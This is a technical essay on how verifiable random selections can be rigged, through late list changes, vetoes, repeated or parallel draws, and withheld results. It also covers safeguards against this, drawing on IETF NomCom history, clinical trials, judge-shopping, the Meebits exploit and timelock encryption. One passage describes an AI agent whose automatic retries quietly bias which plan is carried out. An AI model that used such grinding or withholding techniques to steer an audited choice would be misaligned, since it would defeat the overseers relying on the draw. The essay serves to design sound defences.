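Eastlake's invented example in RFC 3797 shows how sensitive a draw can be to changes in the list. The published hash leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 25, the number of people on the list, so the first person selected is number 17, Lee. The hash depends only on the lottery and racing results, so changing the list doesn't affect it. But adding or removing a name changes the divisor, which can change who is selected.

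| Change to the list | Names | Remainder | First person selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the last two names | 23 | 0 | John (1) |
| Delete the last name | 24 | 17 | Longsuffering (18) |
| None | 25 | 16 | Lee (17) |
| Append one name | 26 | 21 | Sloth (22) |
| Append two names | 27 | 8 | Handsome (9) |
| Append three names | 28 | 9 | Cassandra (10) |

The position of the change matters too. Inserting a name near the top moves everyone below it down one place, so position 22 goes to Pride instead of Sloth. Inserting it at position 22 selects the new name. Eastlake asks whether a late name should go at the beginning, at the end, or in alphabetical order, and concludes that if an administrator decides this after seeing the random numbers, the public can no longer verify that the choice was fair. Every later selection may also change, because each one uses a new divisor.

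The utility's manager can do the same with the seed 91,352. Adding two plans at the top of the list makes plan 7 the ninth of 22, and 91,352 divided by 22 leaves a remainder of 8, which selects the ninth entry. If the rules allow only withdrawals, the manager has to remove five plans. Without plans 1 to 4 and plan 20, the list has 15 entries, the remainder is 2, and the third entry is plan 7. Both methods keep the remaining plans in their original order and use correct arithmetic.

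If the manager can insert plans anywhere in the list after the draw, they can guarantee the selection of plan 7, whatever the seed, by adding a copy of it with some trivial difference at the position that wins in the longer list.

### Hashing the list into the seed

If the seed for the draw depends on the commitment, as in NoCherry, a manager who knows the beacon value can keep changing the commitment's salt until plan 7 wins. A dishonest data holder could search for a convenient sample in the same way.

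Each new salt gives plan 7 a 1 in 20 chance, so the probability of success within *t* attempts is

$$1 - \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^t$$

The manager needs 20 attempts on average, and 90 attempts are enough 99 per cent of the time. A laptop can make them in well under a second. Mixing the list into the seed therefore does not protect against late amendments, and relying parties still need evidence that the commitment was made before the draw.

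Thomson's alternative to RFC 3797 ranks entries by the hashes of their labels, as Hoffman's method does with names, except that the lowest value wins. Adding or removing one entry leaves the order of the others unchanged, so the manager would gain nothing by withdrawing five losing plans. Thomson counts this as an advantage over RFC 3797 and would allow changes to the list after the draw "if those changes can be justified". For additions, the advantage holds only if the new entry's label was also fixed before the seed was known. Otherwise the manager could keep rewording a new plan's label until it came first, which would take about 21 attempts with 20 plans already on the list.

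### Disqualifying the winner

Disqualifying a plan seems a smaller change than inserting one, because it only removes a plan. Suppose the utility uses the seed to put all 20 plans in a random order, and the next plan takes over if the winner is disqualified. Suppose also that the manager wants one particular plan out of *n* and may reject up to *d* plans without giving a reason.

The target is equally likely to be in any place in the order. If it is in place *r*, the manager has to reject the *r* − 1 plans ahead of it, which is possible when *r* is no more than *d* + 1. Therefore

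$$\Pr[\text{target wins}] = \frac{d+1}{n}$$

With 20 plans, three free vetoes raise plan 7's chance of winning from 5 to 20 per cent, and nine raise it to 50 per cent. Vetoes also help a manager who has no particular plan in mind but prefers cheap ones. Without vetoes, the winner is on average between the tenth and eleventh cheapest. With three, the manager can take the cheapest of the first four plans in the drawn order, which is on average about the fourth cheapest of the 20. This brings back much of the pressure towards plans that save money by omitting unwritten precautions.

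Vetoes are much weaker if each one requires a real defect in the plan. Suppose the utility deliberately lists three plans with hidden defects and can choose whether to reveal each defect. Plan 7 wins only if it comes ahead of the 16 other plans that the utility cannot reject, so its chance is 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent, the same as in an honest draw among the 17 sound plans. The utility would need 15 defective plans on the list to give plan 7 a 20 per cent chance.

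Verification therefore has to finish before the freeze. If the verifier examined only the winning plan after the draw, the utility could look hard for faults in a plan it disliked and accept a favourite after a quick check. Thomson describes a similar problem with human volunteers. An organiser who prefers the substitute may make little effort to confirm that the selected person is available, and Thomson acknowledges that the process requires some trust in the organiser to withstand this.

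### Evidence from clinical trials

In a clinical trial, which assigns each new patient at random to a treatment or a control group, staff who can foresee the next assignment may change whom they enroll. *Allocation concealment* means hiding that assignment from the staff who recruit patients until the patient has joined. Without it, a doctor who knows that the next place is in the control group may ask a patient to come back tomorrow or give the place to somebody sicker. The sequence is still random, but the doctor has fitted the patients to it, just as the manager would fit the list of plans to a known seed.

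Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on the same question. Within each meta-analysis, they compared well-concealed trials with poorly concealed ones using the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit by 41 per cent on average, and unclear concealment by 30 per cent. With a 41 per cent exaggeration, a treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.8 would appear to have one of about 0.47. In *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, also published in 1995, Schulz collected accounts of staff who had held assignment envelopes up to a bright light to read them.

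A larger study by Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012) found a smaller effect. It combined data on 1,973 trials from 234 meta-analyses and estimated an average exaggeration of 7 per cent when concealment was inadequate or unclear. The exaggeration was about 15 per cent for outcomes that depended on someone's judgement. Trials with poor concealment may have other weaknesses, so tampering may not explain the whole difference. The studies are still good evidence that an unconcealed draw is a practical problem, even among professionals who don't intend to commit fraud, but they cannot show how often the operator of an AI system would behave the same way.

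### Keeping the numbers fixed

Under RFC 3797, the organiser keeps to the announced schedule, includes everyone whose eligibility is uncertain, and never changes the numbering after publication. If the draw selects someone who turns out to be ineligible, the organiser skips that person and takes the next name. The organiser automatically rejects any complaint about being left off the list if it arrives after the deadline.

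If Lee proves ineligible in Eastlake's example, the other nine members keep their places and Sloth becomes the tenth. Deleting Lee and recalculating would put Chastity first and could change all the other selections. In general, *U* doubtful entries can affect at most *U* places. Skipping invalid entries also keeps the draw fair, because the remaining entries are still in random order. If three of the utility's 20 plans were invalid, each of the other 17 would have a 1 in 17 chance of being selected.

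Restarting the draw because of a bad entry gives the organiser a motive to include one. When the IETF restarted its selection in 2006, Henrik (2006), a participant on its mailing list, agreed with Eastlake that an ineligible name did not justify a restart. He warned that an organiser could include such names on purpose as a pretext for a new draw, though he did not suspect that this had happened.

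A fixed list also makes honest mistakes easier to correct. In August 2022, Rich Salz, the chair of the IETF's nominations committee, announced a result that nobody could repeat. The IETF's *NomCom selection is wrong* (2022) attributed the error to an unsorted list and a count that was off by one. About six hours later, according to the IETF's *Corrected announcement of NomCom members* (2022), Salz reran the algorithm on the list he had posted on 25 July, and several people verified the result. He had already emailed members to welcome them based on the first calculation. But the posted list and the lottery results allowed only one correct answer, so he didn't have to choose between the two results.

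Someone who amends an unpublished list may be unable to prove when they did it. Ralph Droms, who chaired an earlier committee, NomCom05, said he had added a volunteer before the close of trading on 6 October but had mistakenly posted a version without the name. Outsiders could not confirm this from the posted list, but a published commitment to the longer list would have settled the question.

The rules for skipping entries must also be fixed before the draw. In 2019, the chair of the IETF's nominations committee changed how the limit on members from one company was applied after the draw had taken place. The IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019) no longer counted the affiliations of the current and past chairs, which restored the sixth person in the random order. The numbering and the seeds stayed the same, so the effect was small and anyone could see it. But the names of the people affected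 were already public when the chair made the change. The utility's manifest should state each ground for rejection precisely enough that nobody needs to interpret it after the draw.

Refusing late additions can exclude eligible people. Salz reported that a gap in the registration process had left about seven apparently eligible people off the 2022 list. Each lost roughly a 1 in 27 chance of being selected. Eastlake's draft *Verifiable Random Selection* (2024) requires the organiser to reject a late challenge even if the delay was not the challenger's fault. This rule is easier to accept for plans than for people, because plans have no claim to equal treatment. If an engineer finds a better schedule on Friday afternoon, the utility loses some savings by waiting until next year's draw, but it still has 20 verified schedules.

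### Replacing a winner who drops out

People can also refuse to serve, and the IETF's usual practice has been to go down the list. *Nomcom 2015* (Alvestrand, 2015) announced a "re-run" of the selection in July 2015, after one volunteer withdrew. The re-run used the same algorithm and seeds, so it produced the same order, and the eleventh person on the list took the open place.

The 2022 committee had to try several replacements for one seat. A selected volunteer had stopped replying, and on 16 August the IETF's *One week left to object* (2022) publicly named the next three people in line. Six days later, Salz (2022) reported in *Next steps after objection resolution* that the eleventh and thirteenth people had declined and that the twelfth would have been the third member from Huawei, when the rules allow only two. The fourteenth accepted. Someone appealed, arguing that Salz should have run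 the selection again. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2022-2023 Final Report*, the decision upheld his plan, and somebody filed a correction saying that the rule was unclear and did not match practice.

With a public order of alternates, a person who declines also knows who will take the seat, so declining can amount to handing it to a friend. Eastlake's 2023 and 2024 drafts therefore provide for a small new draw among the people who remain when someone declines or cannot be reached. When the organiser removes someone to enforce a rule, such as the limit on affiliations, the next person on the list still takes the place, and the organiser should announce the reason.

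The organiser can hold the new draw without waiting for another lottery. Before naming the public sources of randomness, the organiser picks a secret value R, hashes it repeatedly, perhaps 20 times, and publishes only the last hash. When someone declines, the organiser reveals the hash before that one. Anyone can check the revealed hash by hashing it once and seeing that the result matches the published one. Combining the revealed hash with the original lottery results gives a new order. The organiser cannot steer this order, because nobody knew the lottery results when the organiser chose R.

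The Eastlake draft of June 2023 made this new draw the standard response to a refusal. The 2024 version makes it optional, provided the organiser announces it in advance, and notes that people disagree about whether handing over a seat is a problem. Under either version, the 2022 selection would have needed three extra draws.

In a lottery among *n* plans, hiding the next alternate gives only limited protection. A manager who wants one particular plan and has *d* vetoes still gets it with probability (*d* + 1)/*n*, because rejecting every other plan doesn't require knowing what comes next. Secrecy slightly hinders a manager who just wants a cheap plan. With 20 plans ranked from cheapest to most expensive, one veto and a public order, the winner's average rank is 7. If the replacement is unknown, the manager's best strategy is to reject any plan outside the ten cheapest, and the average rises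 to 7.9. Without a veto, it is 10.5.

The organiser who holds R can also calculate the next result in advance, so the order is secret only from everyone else. In the discussion before the 2023 draft, Christian Huitema suggested committing to replacement seeds in this way. Rescorla (2023), in *On 3797 alternatives*, replied that several people should each commit to a value, so that one honest participant would be enough. All of them would then have to cooperate to open the values, so any one of them could obstruct the replacement.

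Other organisations have chosen a simple reserve list. Karrenberg (2022) drafted rules for one at RIPE, a European community of network operators, after RIPE's nominations committee recommended having one. For plans, the equivalent of a refusal is a failure that the committer can influence, such as a pump that the utility says has broken. Having an independent engineer confirm the failure limits the utility's vetoes more than keeping the order of alternates secret.

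### Stopping a dangerous plan

One objection to fixing the list is that a serious flaw in a plan may be found only after the draw. Suppose the draw selects plan 7, and the next day a fire officer notices that it would stop both pumping stations in the same week. The plan is on the list, its certificate is correct, and it breaks no rule in the specification, but carrying it out just to keep the lottery fair would be absurd.

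The utility can let someone stop the plan without letting them choose its replacement. The manifest would name the people who may order a stop and require them to record their reason. The regulator can hold the record privately if publishing it would help a saboteur. The manifest would also specify whether a stop leads automatically to the next plan in the random order or to a *fallback action* chosen in advance, such as repeating last year's schedule.

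Moving to the next plan keeps the benefit of the 20 verified alternatives, but it lets whoever can stop a plan veto it and get another. With the fallback, a manager who stops plan 13 gets last year's schedule and no second chance at plan 7, whose probability stays at 5 per cent. However, a manager who prefers last year's schedule to most of the new ones can easily get it by stopping the plan that was drawn. The fire service has no interest in the cost of maintenance, so it is sensible to use the next alternate when the fire service orders the stop and the fallback when the utility does.

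The reason for a stop should also apply to every plan still on the list. If the fire officer's objection leads to a new rule about hydrants, the verifier should check all 20 plans against it before anyone looks for a replacement, and the utility should skip every plan that fails without renumbering the rest. Checking every plan prevents the utility from rejecting plan 13 for a fault it would overlook in plan 7.

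Recording the reason for each stop makes abuse easier to detect over time, though it cannot rule out abuse in a single draw. If the utility stops the winning plan in six years out of ten, and the replacement is cheaper every time, the regulator has grounds to take away the utility's power to order a stop.

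## Resubmitting until the draw is favourable

The utility's manager can also keep the same list and ask for another draw. Suppose the seed selects plan 13. The manager reports a computer fault, freezes the same 20 plans again, and names next Friday's beacon value as the new seed. Each repeat draw follows every rule. If the manager can keep redrawing, plan 7 is certain to win eventually, after 20 draws on average.

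The damage depends on *k*, the number of draws among which the committer can choose. An honest procedure has *k* = 1.

### What k draws can achieve

Suppose the committer sees *k* draws, X₁ to X_k, each from the same distribution P, and keeps one of them. Let Q be the distribution of the plan it keeps. For any set A of plans, the kept plan can belong to A only if at least one of the draws did, so

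$$Q(A) \;\le\; \Pr[X_1 \in A \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } X_k \in A] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(A) \;=\; k\,P(A)$$

A similar argument covers any hidden cost *c* that is never negative. The cost of the kept plan is one of the *k* costs, so it cannot exceed their total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} c(X_i)\Big] \;=\; k\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]$$

The bound holds even if the draws aren't independent, and whether the committer inspects all of them before choosing or stops at the first one it likes. It also holds for flaws that nobody has noticed. If the committer changes the list between draws, the bound is the sum of the chances for each draw instead of *k*P(A).

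Drawing *k* times and keeping a favourable result multiplies the quantilizer's limit on expected harm by *k*, from 1/*q* to *k*/*q* times the base distribution's expected harm. When the utility draws from the cheapest 20 of 400 plans, five draws raise the limit from 20 to 100 times. A single draw from the cheapest four plans would have the same limit.

If the target has a chance *b* in each of *k* independent draws, the committer's best chance of getting it is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*. For plan 7, *b* is 5 per cent.

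| Draws (*k*) | Best chance of plan 7 | Upper bound (*k* × 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 25% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 100% |
| 60 | 95.4% | No limit |

Some of the earlier attacks are special cases. A party that opens last in commit-reveal chooses between two seeds, so *k* = 2 and its chance is 9.75 per cent. A manager with *d* vetoes chooses among *d* + 1 plans and reaches the upper bound because no plan comes up twice.

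A manager who just wants a cheap schedule causes the same problem. The cheapest of five draws costs about £4.06 million on average, compared with £4.2 million for an honest draw and £4.0 million for plan 7, the cheapest plan. Picking the cheapest of five draws therefore recovers 70 per cent of what the lottery costs the utility. Plan 7 is selected whenever it is drawn, so its chance rises to 22.6 per cent.

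### Several commitments at once

Repeating the draw every Friday takes weeks, and the regulator would probably notice. The utility could instead prepare five manifests on Monday for the same 20 plans, each with new salts, and obtain a timestamp for all five. If the seed for each draw depends on the commitment's hash, as in NoCherry, Friday's beacon value produces five unrelated results. The utility then shows the regulator the manifest whose draw selected plan 7 or, if none did, the one whose draw selected the cheapest plan, and does not disclose the other four.

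This is the same attack as retrying in sequence, since the bound depends only on how many results the committer can choose from. It is harder to detect because the manifest the regulator sees has a genuine timestamp from before the seed, the calculation is correct, and the draw happens on the announced day. Karamuk and colleagues point out that the anchor rule doesn't prevent the attack, because all the commitments can name the same beacon round. They credit Kroll and colleagues with describing an analogous attack, and note that blockchain researchers call it *grinding*.

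Hashing the list into the seed reduces the damage, because 20 manifests then give plan 7 a 64 per cent chance instead of making its selection certain. But an extra manifest takes almost no effort, so the utility could prepare 60.

### The effect on audits and penalties

Karamuk and colleagues calculate how hidden attempts affect an audit of private data when the data holder wants the sample to miss its bad items. If a single sample catches at least one bad item with probability P, then *g* independent samples all do so with probability P^*g*, so the data holder escapes with probability 1 − P^*g*.

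In the earlier example of 1,000 items with ten bad ones and a 10 per cent sample, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88. With 50 bad items, they raise it only from 0.0045 to 0.022. A random audit is therefore still effective against widespread faults after a few hidden attempts, but it becomes almost useless when there are few faults.

Large penalties cannot easily make up for this. Suppose the data holder gains G if a single bad item escapes and loses R if the auditor finds it, and cares only about the average outcome. Cheating doesn't pay if

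$$p\,R \;\ge\; (1-p)\,G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{R}{G} \;\ge\; \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where *p* is the probability of being caught. With a 10 per cent sample, *p* is 0.1 and the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the auditor catches the item only if all five samples include it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The penalty must then be at least 99,999 times the gain. If hiding a faulty test question is worth £10,000, the required fine rises from £90,000 to about £1 billion. Karamuk and colleagues conclude that an audit needs both credible penalties and a limit on repeated attempts.

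The calculation assumes that the extra attempts stay hidden. A lottery among plans doesn't itself expose wrongdoing, so a penalty would have to apply to making an extra draw, and it would deter the manager only if the regulator had a reasonable chance of finding out.

### Buying until a rare item appears

In May 2021, an attacker used repeated draws to obtain a rare Meebit, one of a series of digital collectibles that the company Larva Labs issued on a blockchain. Each buyer received a random item when it was created, or *minted*. A program on a blockchain can *revert* a transaction, which cancels its effects, although the sender still pays a fee. According to *Analysis of the Meebits exploit*, the attacker had a list of the rare items and reverted every transaction that would not mint one of them. The attacker obtained one before Larva Labs paused minting, and sold it for 200 ether.

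MyCrypto reports that Meebits were still assigned at random. Each draw was fair, but the attacker could discard the result, so the odds for a single draw were irrelevant.

The attacker spent about $20,000 an hour on fees, by his own account in CryptoSlate's *Ultra-rare Meebit NFT minted via exploit sells for $765,000*, and also had to buy more of the older collectibles that entitled their owners to a Meebit. He said his eventual gain was well below the sale price. Charging for each draw can therefore limit *k*, but the fee has to match what is at stake. For the utility, it would need to exceed £0.2 million, the average saving from another draw if the first one selected the most expensive plan. The utility would have to pay the same fee even if a redraw were needed through no fault of its own.

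### Filing lawsuits until the right judge appears

Many American courts assign new cases to judges at random so that the parties cannot choose. Lawyers have tried to get round this by filing several similar suits, either at once or one after another. *Boe v. Marshall* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) cites a lawyer who filed 13 very similar suits and dropped all but one so that he could select the judge. In another case, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed six suits and dropped the five that were not before the preferred judge. If a court has ten judges, a single suit has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the preferred one. The chance that at least one suit does so rises to 47 per cent with six suits and 75 per cent with 13.

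*Boe v. Marshall* concerns a disputed case of refiling in sequence. In April 2022, two teams of lawyers separately challenged an Alabama law that made certain medical treatments for transgender minors a crime. Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock (2023) give the order of events in *Final Report of Inquiry*. On 15 April, the court randomly assigned one of the cases to Judge Liles Burke. At 4:41 that afternoon, another judge, who was busy with a criminal trial, transferred the second case to him. Both teams had dropped their cases by 6:33 p.m. One of the teams then filed a new case with different plaintiffs in a neighbouring district.

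Proctor and his two fellow judges took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers involved and concluded that some had tried to get around random assignment. The manoeuvre failed because the new case also went to Burke. He then granted the emergency relief the lawyers had expected him to refuse.

In February 2025, Burke publicly reprimanded two of the lawyers for judge-shopping and removed them from the case. He sanctioned a third for misleading the panel, not for the refiling. Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reports that a related criminal charge against the third lawyer was later dismissed.

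Whether the refiling broke any rule is still in dispute. The federal rules of procedure let plaintiffs drop a case voluntarily, and seven law professors told the appeals court that federal law doesn't forbid judge-shopping, according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. The sanctioned lawyers said they had only wanted a randomly assigned judge, which they didn't have in the case that reached Burke by transfer. In January 2026, two of them were still asking the appeals court to overturn the sanctions.

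The case is useful for designing a lottery even while the appeal is undecided. The rules allowed withdrawal, and the two sides disagreed about whether that included withdrawing to get another draw. One of the lawyers testified that a court with this problem would probably have a local rule to address it, as many courts do. The simplest rule returns a refiled case to its original judge. Likewise, if the utility submits the same decision again, it should get plan 13 again.

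### Automatic retries

Software can increase *k* without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose an AI agent drafts 20 plans, has them verified and frozen, runs the draw, and sends the selected plan to the utility's work-order system. If that system returns an error, the agent drafts a similar list and draws again.

An error unrelated to the plan, such as a network failure, leaves the odds unchanged. But suppose the work-order system rejects any plan that needs more than four crews in one week, as 15 of the 20 plans do. Plan 7 does not, because one crew services both pumping stations in a single visit. An agent that keeps retrying until the system accepts a plan will carry out plan 7 with probability 1 in 5. The agent has no preference for plan 7, and its log contains only routine errors.

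The utility can avoid this by checking before the freeze that the work-order system accepts every plan. The agent should also save the seed and the result before it does anything that might fail, so that a retry continues with the same winner.

Chainlink, which provides verifiable random numbers to programs on blockchains, gives developers similar advice in its *VRF Security Considerations*. It suggests that a program only store the number when it arrives and carry out any complicated action later, in a separate step. If the program fails while receiving a number, the service will not try to deliver it again.

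Chainlink also describes cancelling or repeating any request as an incorrect use of the service. Developers who allow either must prevent anyone from discarding an unfavourable number. Before requesting the number, they should also record every user action that could affect the outcome and stop accepting input. A program that followed this order would not have let a Meebits buyer cancel a purchase after seeing the item.

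The developer cannot rule out every redraw. The operators who add blocks to a blockchain could in principle rewrite its recent history and move a request into a different block, which would produce a new random number. An unpredictable seed doesn't ensure that *k* = 1, because the operators could reject the old number even though they couldn't predict the new one. Chainlink advises waiting for enough further blocks to make rewriting unprofitable for the amount at stake.

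### One commitment per name

NoCherry limits repeated attempts by giving each audit a name, under which each server accepts only one commitment. The name consists of the committer's public key, a label for a series of commitments, and a number within the series. A server will not accept another commitment under a used name, even after deleting the first.

The regulator would choose the name for the utility's draw in advance, and the servers whose receipts it requires. As long as at least one of these servers is honest, only one commitment can obtain a full set of receipts. If the utility sent one manifest to some honest servers and a different one to the rest, neither manifest would get a full set. After the draw, the regulator would also ask the servers directly what they registered, so the utility could not hide a result by withholding the receipts.

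The rule doesn't work if the regulator accepts whatever name the utility presents. The utility could register five manifests under five names and submit the one with the best result. The servers' published lists can expose extra attempts under one key, but anyone can create another key for free, and the lists don't show when two keys belong to the same organisation. Karamuk and colleagues therefore leave this problem to whoever runs the audit. Their planned video benchmark is invitation-only and gives each institution a single identity.

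A regulated utility is easier to control than an anonymous data holder. The regulator can register one key for it and specify one name for each year's schedule, such as "maintenance 2027, draw 1". The utility could still make draws under other names, but the regulator would reject the results.

The regulator also has to decide what counts as the same decision. In March, the utility might request a new name for a "revised maintenance schedule" that covers the same pumps. Granting it would give the manager a second draw without any server breaking the rule. The regulator could define each name by the pumps and dates it covers, so that a revision gets a new name only if it concerns different work.

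### When a redraw is legitimate

A redraw is fair if the reason for it would have applied whichever plan had won. Suppose the rules allow at most one redraw. Let r(a) be the probability of a redraw when plan *a* wins the first draw, and let ρ be the overall probability of a redraw. The final probability of plan *a* is then

$$Q(a) \;=\; P(a)\,\big[\,1 - r(a) + \rho\,\big]$$

If a redraw is equally likely whichever plan wins, r(a) equals ρ and each plan's chance stays the same. If the utility asks for a redraw whenever one of the ten most expensive plans wins, r is 0 for plan 7 and ρ is 0.5, so plan 7's chance rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

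The formula also shows why a genuine fault doesn't always justify a redraw. Suppose a server signed its receipt with an expired key, and the utility would have noticed whichever plan had won. If the utility reports the fault only when an expensive plan wins, the complaint is accurate but the redraw still favours cheap plans. Someone other than the utility should therefore run the same checks after every draw. Complaints about anything visible before the seed is known should also be due before then.

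Most problems don't require a new draw. In 2022, the IETF corrected its miscalculated selection by rerunning the algorithm on the original list and lottery results. The utility could list the following responses in its manifest.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A program crashes after the seed appears | Run it again with the same seed |
| Someone miscalculates the result | Recalculate from the same list and seed |
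| The beacon issues no value | Use the backup source named in the manifest |
| A few plans prove invalid | Skip them without renumbering the rest |
| Somebody knew or rigged the seed | Draw again from the same list with a new seed |
| The world model used the wrong pipe map for every plan | Verify all the plans again, freeze a new list, and draw again |

Only the last two events call for a new random choice, and both depend on evidence that somebody has to judge. The manifest should give that decision to the regulator, state what evidence is sufficient, and set a deadline. It should also name the source and date of the replacement seed. If the manifest allows only one redraw and requires the fallback action when the second draw also fails, *k* stays at 2 even if someone abuses the procedure. The utility should publish the void result alongside the new one, with the reason for replacing it.

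Kroll and colleagues use the term *procedural regularity* to mean making each decision under rules announced beforehand and applied consistently. A redraw can meet this standard if the rules for it were in the manifest. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that following announced rules doesn't make the rules good. A manifest that allowed the utility ten redraws "for operational reasons" would meet the standard and still give plan 7 a 43 per cent chance of being drawn.

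In NoCherry, the relying party may accept a restart under a new name only if every required server responds and none has a commitment under the old name, because then no valid result can exist under the old name. If one server fails after another has registered the commitment, the whole audit fails. Karamuk and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest using a later beacon round to give submissions more time to arrive.

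NoCherry's software retries automatically, but only once, and only if no server has accepted the commitment. An AI agent that runs lotteries without supervision could follow the same rule, retrying after a failed submission but not after a server has registered its list.

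## Withholding the list or the result

A manager who gets only one draw can still try to block its result. Suppose the seed selects position 13 and the manager wanted plan 7. The utility can refuse to release the file and salt for plan 13, so outsiders know which position won but cannot read the plan. It can release plan 13 and then not carry it out. If nobody else knows the draw took place, it can also abandon the draw and act as if it had never made a commitment.

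### How withholding changes the odds

Let P(a) be plan *a*'s chance in the draw, and let w(a) be the probability that the committer withholds when plan *a* wins. Whenever there is no valid result, the utility has to carry out the fallback action, such as last year's schedule. The chance that it carries out plan *a* is then

$$P(a)\,[1 - w(a)] \;\le\; P(a)$$

and the chance of the fallback is W = Σ P(a) w(a). Withholding alone can never raise a plan's chance above its chance in the draw. The manager can reject the other 19 plans, but plan 7 still has to win before the utility can carry it out.

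| When the manager withholds | Chance of plan 7 | Chance of the fallback | Plan 7's share of the drawn plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| One of the 10 most expensive plans wins | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| One of the 15 most expensive plans wins | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Any plan except plan 7 wins | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The last column matters to anyone who judges the lottery by its record. Suppose each year's list contains one dangerous plan, which is also the cheapest. If the manager withholds the ten most expensive plans, a regulator studying the drawn plans that the utility carried out will find 10 per cent of them dangerous, and may conclude that the verifier passes twice as many bad plans as it does. If the manager withheld only the dangerous plan, the regulator would find no dangerous plans and might conclude that the verifier passes none.

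The expected harm has a similar limit. If c(a) is the hidden harm of plan *a* and c(f) that of the fallback, neither of them negative, then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,[1-w(a)]\,c(a) \;+\; W\,c(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[c] + W\,c(f)$$

With a harmless fallback, withholding cannot do more expected harm than an honest draw.

The odds change if the utility gets a new draw after withholding, because the manager can then choose between two results and obtain plan 7 with probability 9.75 per cent. Withholding also helps a manager who likes the fallback. Suppose the fallback is last year's schedule, which would cost £4.1 million. Fifteen of the 20 plans cost more, so a manager who wants to save money withholds three times out of four. The average cost drops from £4.2 million to about £4.09 million, and the lottery has very little effect on which plan is used.

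### Refusing to open the list

Publishing the whole list prevents the utility from withholding plan 13, since anyone can look it up. If the timetable has to stay secret, the officials who see the plans in confidence should also receive the salts before the seed appears. They can then open any plan without the utility's help. If they had to request the salts after the draw, the utility could refuse. The public has to trust these officials not to keep quiet on the utility's behalf.

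If the utility alone holds the salts, relying parties need a rule for what to do when it doesn't open a commitment. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might punish such a committer and assume the worst about the missing file. They compare this to the *spoliation inference*, which American courts can draw against a party that destroys evidence. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow a court to "presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party" if the party lost electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and it intended to deprive the other side of them.

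The regulator would find it hard to meet the requirement of intent, because a utility that derives all its salts from one secret can delete the secret and blame a failed disk. NoCherry's stricter rule counts an unopened item as failed, whatever the reason. Karamuk and colleagues point out that audit standards do the same for a selected item when the auditor cannot apply any procedure to it. The strict rule will sometimes punish an honest utility for losing data, but the utility can guard against that by keeping several copies of the secret.

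Counting silence as failure works better in an audit than in a lottery. The data holder wants to pass the audit, so it gains nothing by hiding a bad item that will be counted as a failure anyway. But in a lottery, if the regulator assumes the worst about plan 13 and rejects it, the utility moves to the fallback, which may be what the manager wanted. Silence therefore has to count against the utility as well as the plan. For example, the regulator could fine the utility or have someone else prepare next year's list.

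### A list that opens itself

With *timelock encryption*, the committer cannot choose whether to open the commitment. The utility encrypts its list on Monday so that nobody can read it before noon on Friday, and after that the utility cannot keep it secret. Older methods relied on a slow calculation, as delay functions do, so faster computers could open the message early. A puzzle that Ron Rivest released in 1999 was meant to take 35 years to solve, but two groups solved it in 2019, one after two months of computing on specialised hardware.

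Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, use the League of Entropy's beacon as the clock. The League's shared secret key is a number *s*, and its public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. When round ρ is due, they publish the signature π = sH(ρ), where H turns the round number into another point. The method also needs a *pairing*, a function *e* of two points for which e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy). The utility picks a secret number *r* and publishes U = rG with the encrypted list. The value that unlocks the list is

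$$e(P, H(\rho))^{r} \;=\; e(G, H(\rho))^{rs} \;=\; e(U, \pi)$$

The utility can calculate the left side on Monday, because it knows *r* and the round number. Everyone else needs the right side, which they can calculate as soon as the League publishes π. The League does no extra work and doesn't need to know that the list exists.

This suits a lottery particularly well because the beacon's random value is a hash of the same signature. If the utility locks its list to the round that supplies the seed, the signature that determines the winner also opens the list. The manager therefore has no time to learn that plan 13 won and decide whether to reveal it.

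Sealed-bid auctions also need to open every bid at once, and *No Peeking! How to Build a Sealed-Bid Auction with On-Chain Timelock Encryption* (Ajienka, 2025) is a guide for developers. A water utility would not want everyone to read its timetable on Friday. Gailly and colleagues note that the sender can encrypt the message with a chosen reader's public key, then timelock the result. If the utility used the regulator's key, only the regulator could read the list, and only after the seed appeared.

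The encrypted file may contain nonsense. Kroll and colleagues mention the board game Diplomacy, in which players write down their moves in secret and a game master has to make sure that nobody has written gibberish. Timelock encryption has no equivalent of the game master, and its decryption check detects a malformed or altered file but doesn't distinguish a maintenance schedule from random text. In a 2023 talk, Gailly and colleagues listed zero-knowledge proofs about the locked contents as future work.

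Sealing gibberish in the timelocked file can even let the manager choose whether to accept the result. Suppose the manifest commits to 20 real plans but the file is gibberish. If the manager likes the winner, the utility apologises for the faulty file and opens the commitment by hand. Otherwise it says nothing. To prevent this, the manifest should state that only the timelocked file counts, and that the fallback applies if the file doesn't match the commitment, even if the utility offers to open the plans itself. The utility would then have to decide whether to seal gibberish before it knew which plan had won.

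A proof supplied with the encrypted list would catch some of these problems before the draw. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) uses a commitment that others can force open and that comes with a validity proof. If the proof is correct, forcing the commitment open will almost certainly yield a message, along with evidence that it is the right one. But that message could still be something other than the list, so the utility would also need to prove that it contains the plans and salts behind the manifest. Until such proofs are practical for documents this complicated, having an official inspect the list beforehand is a more realistic safeguard.

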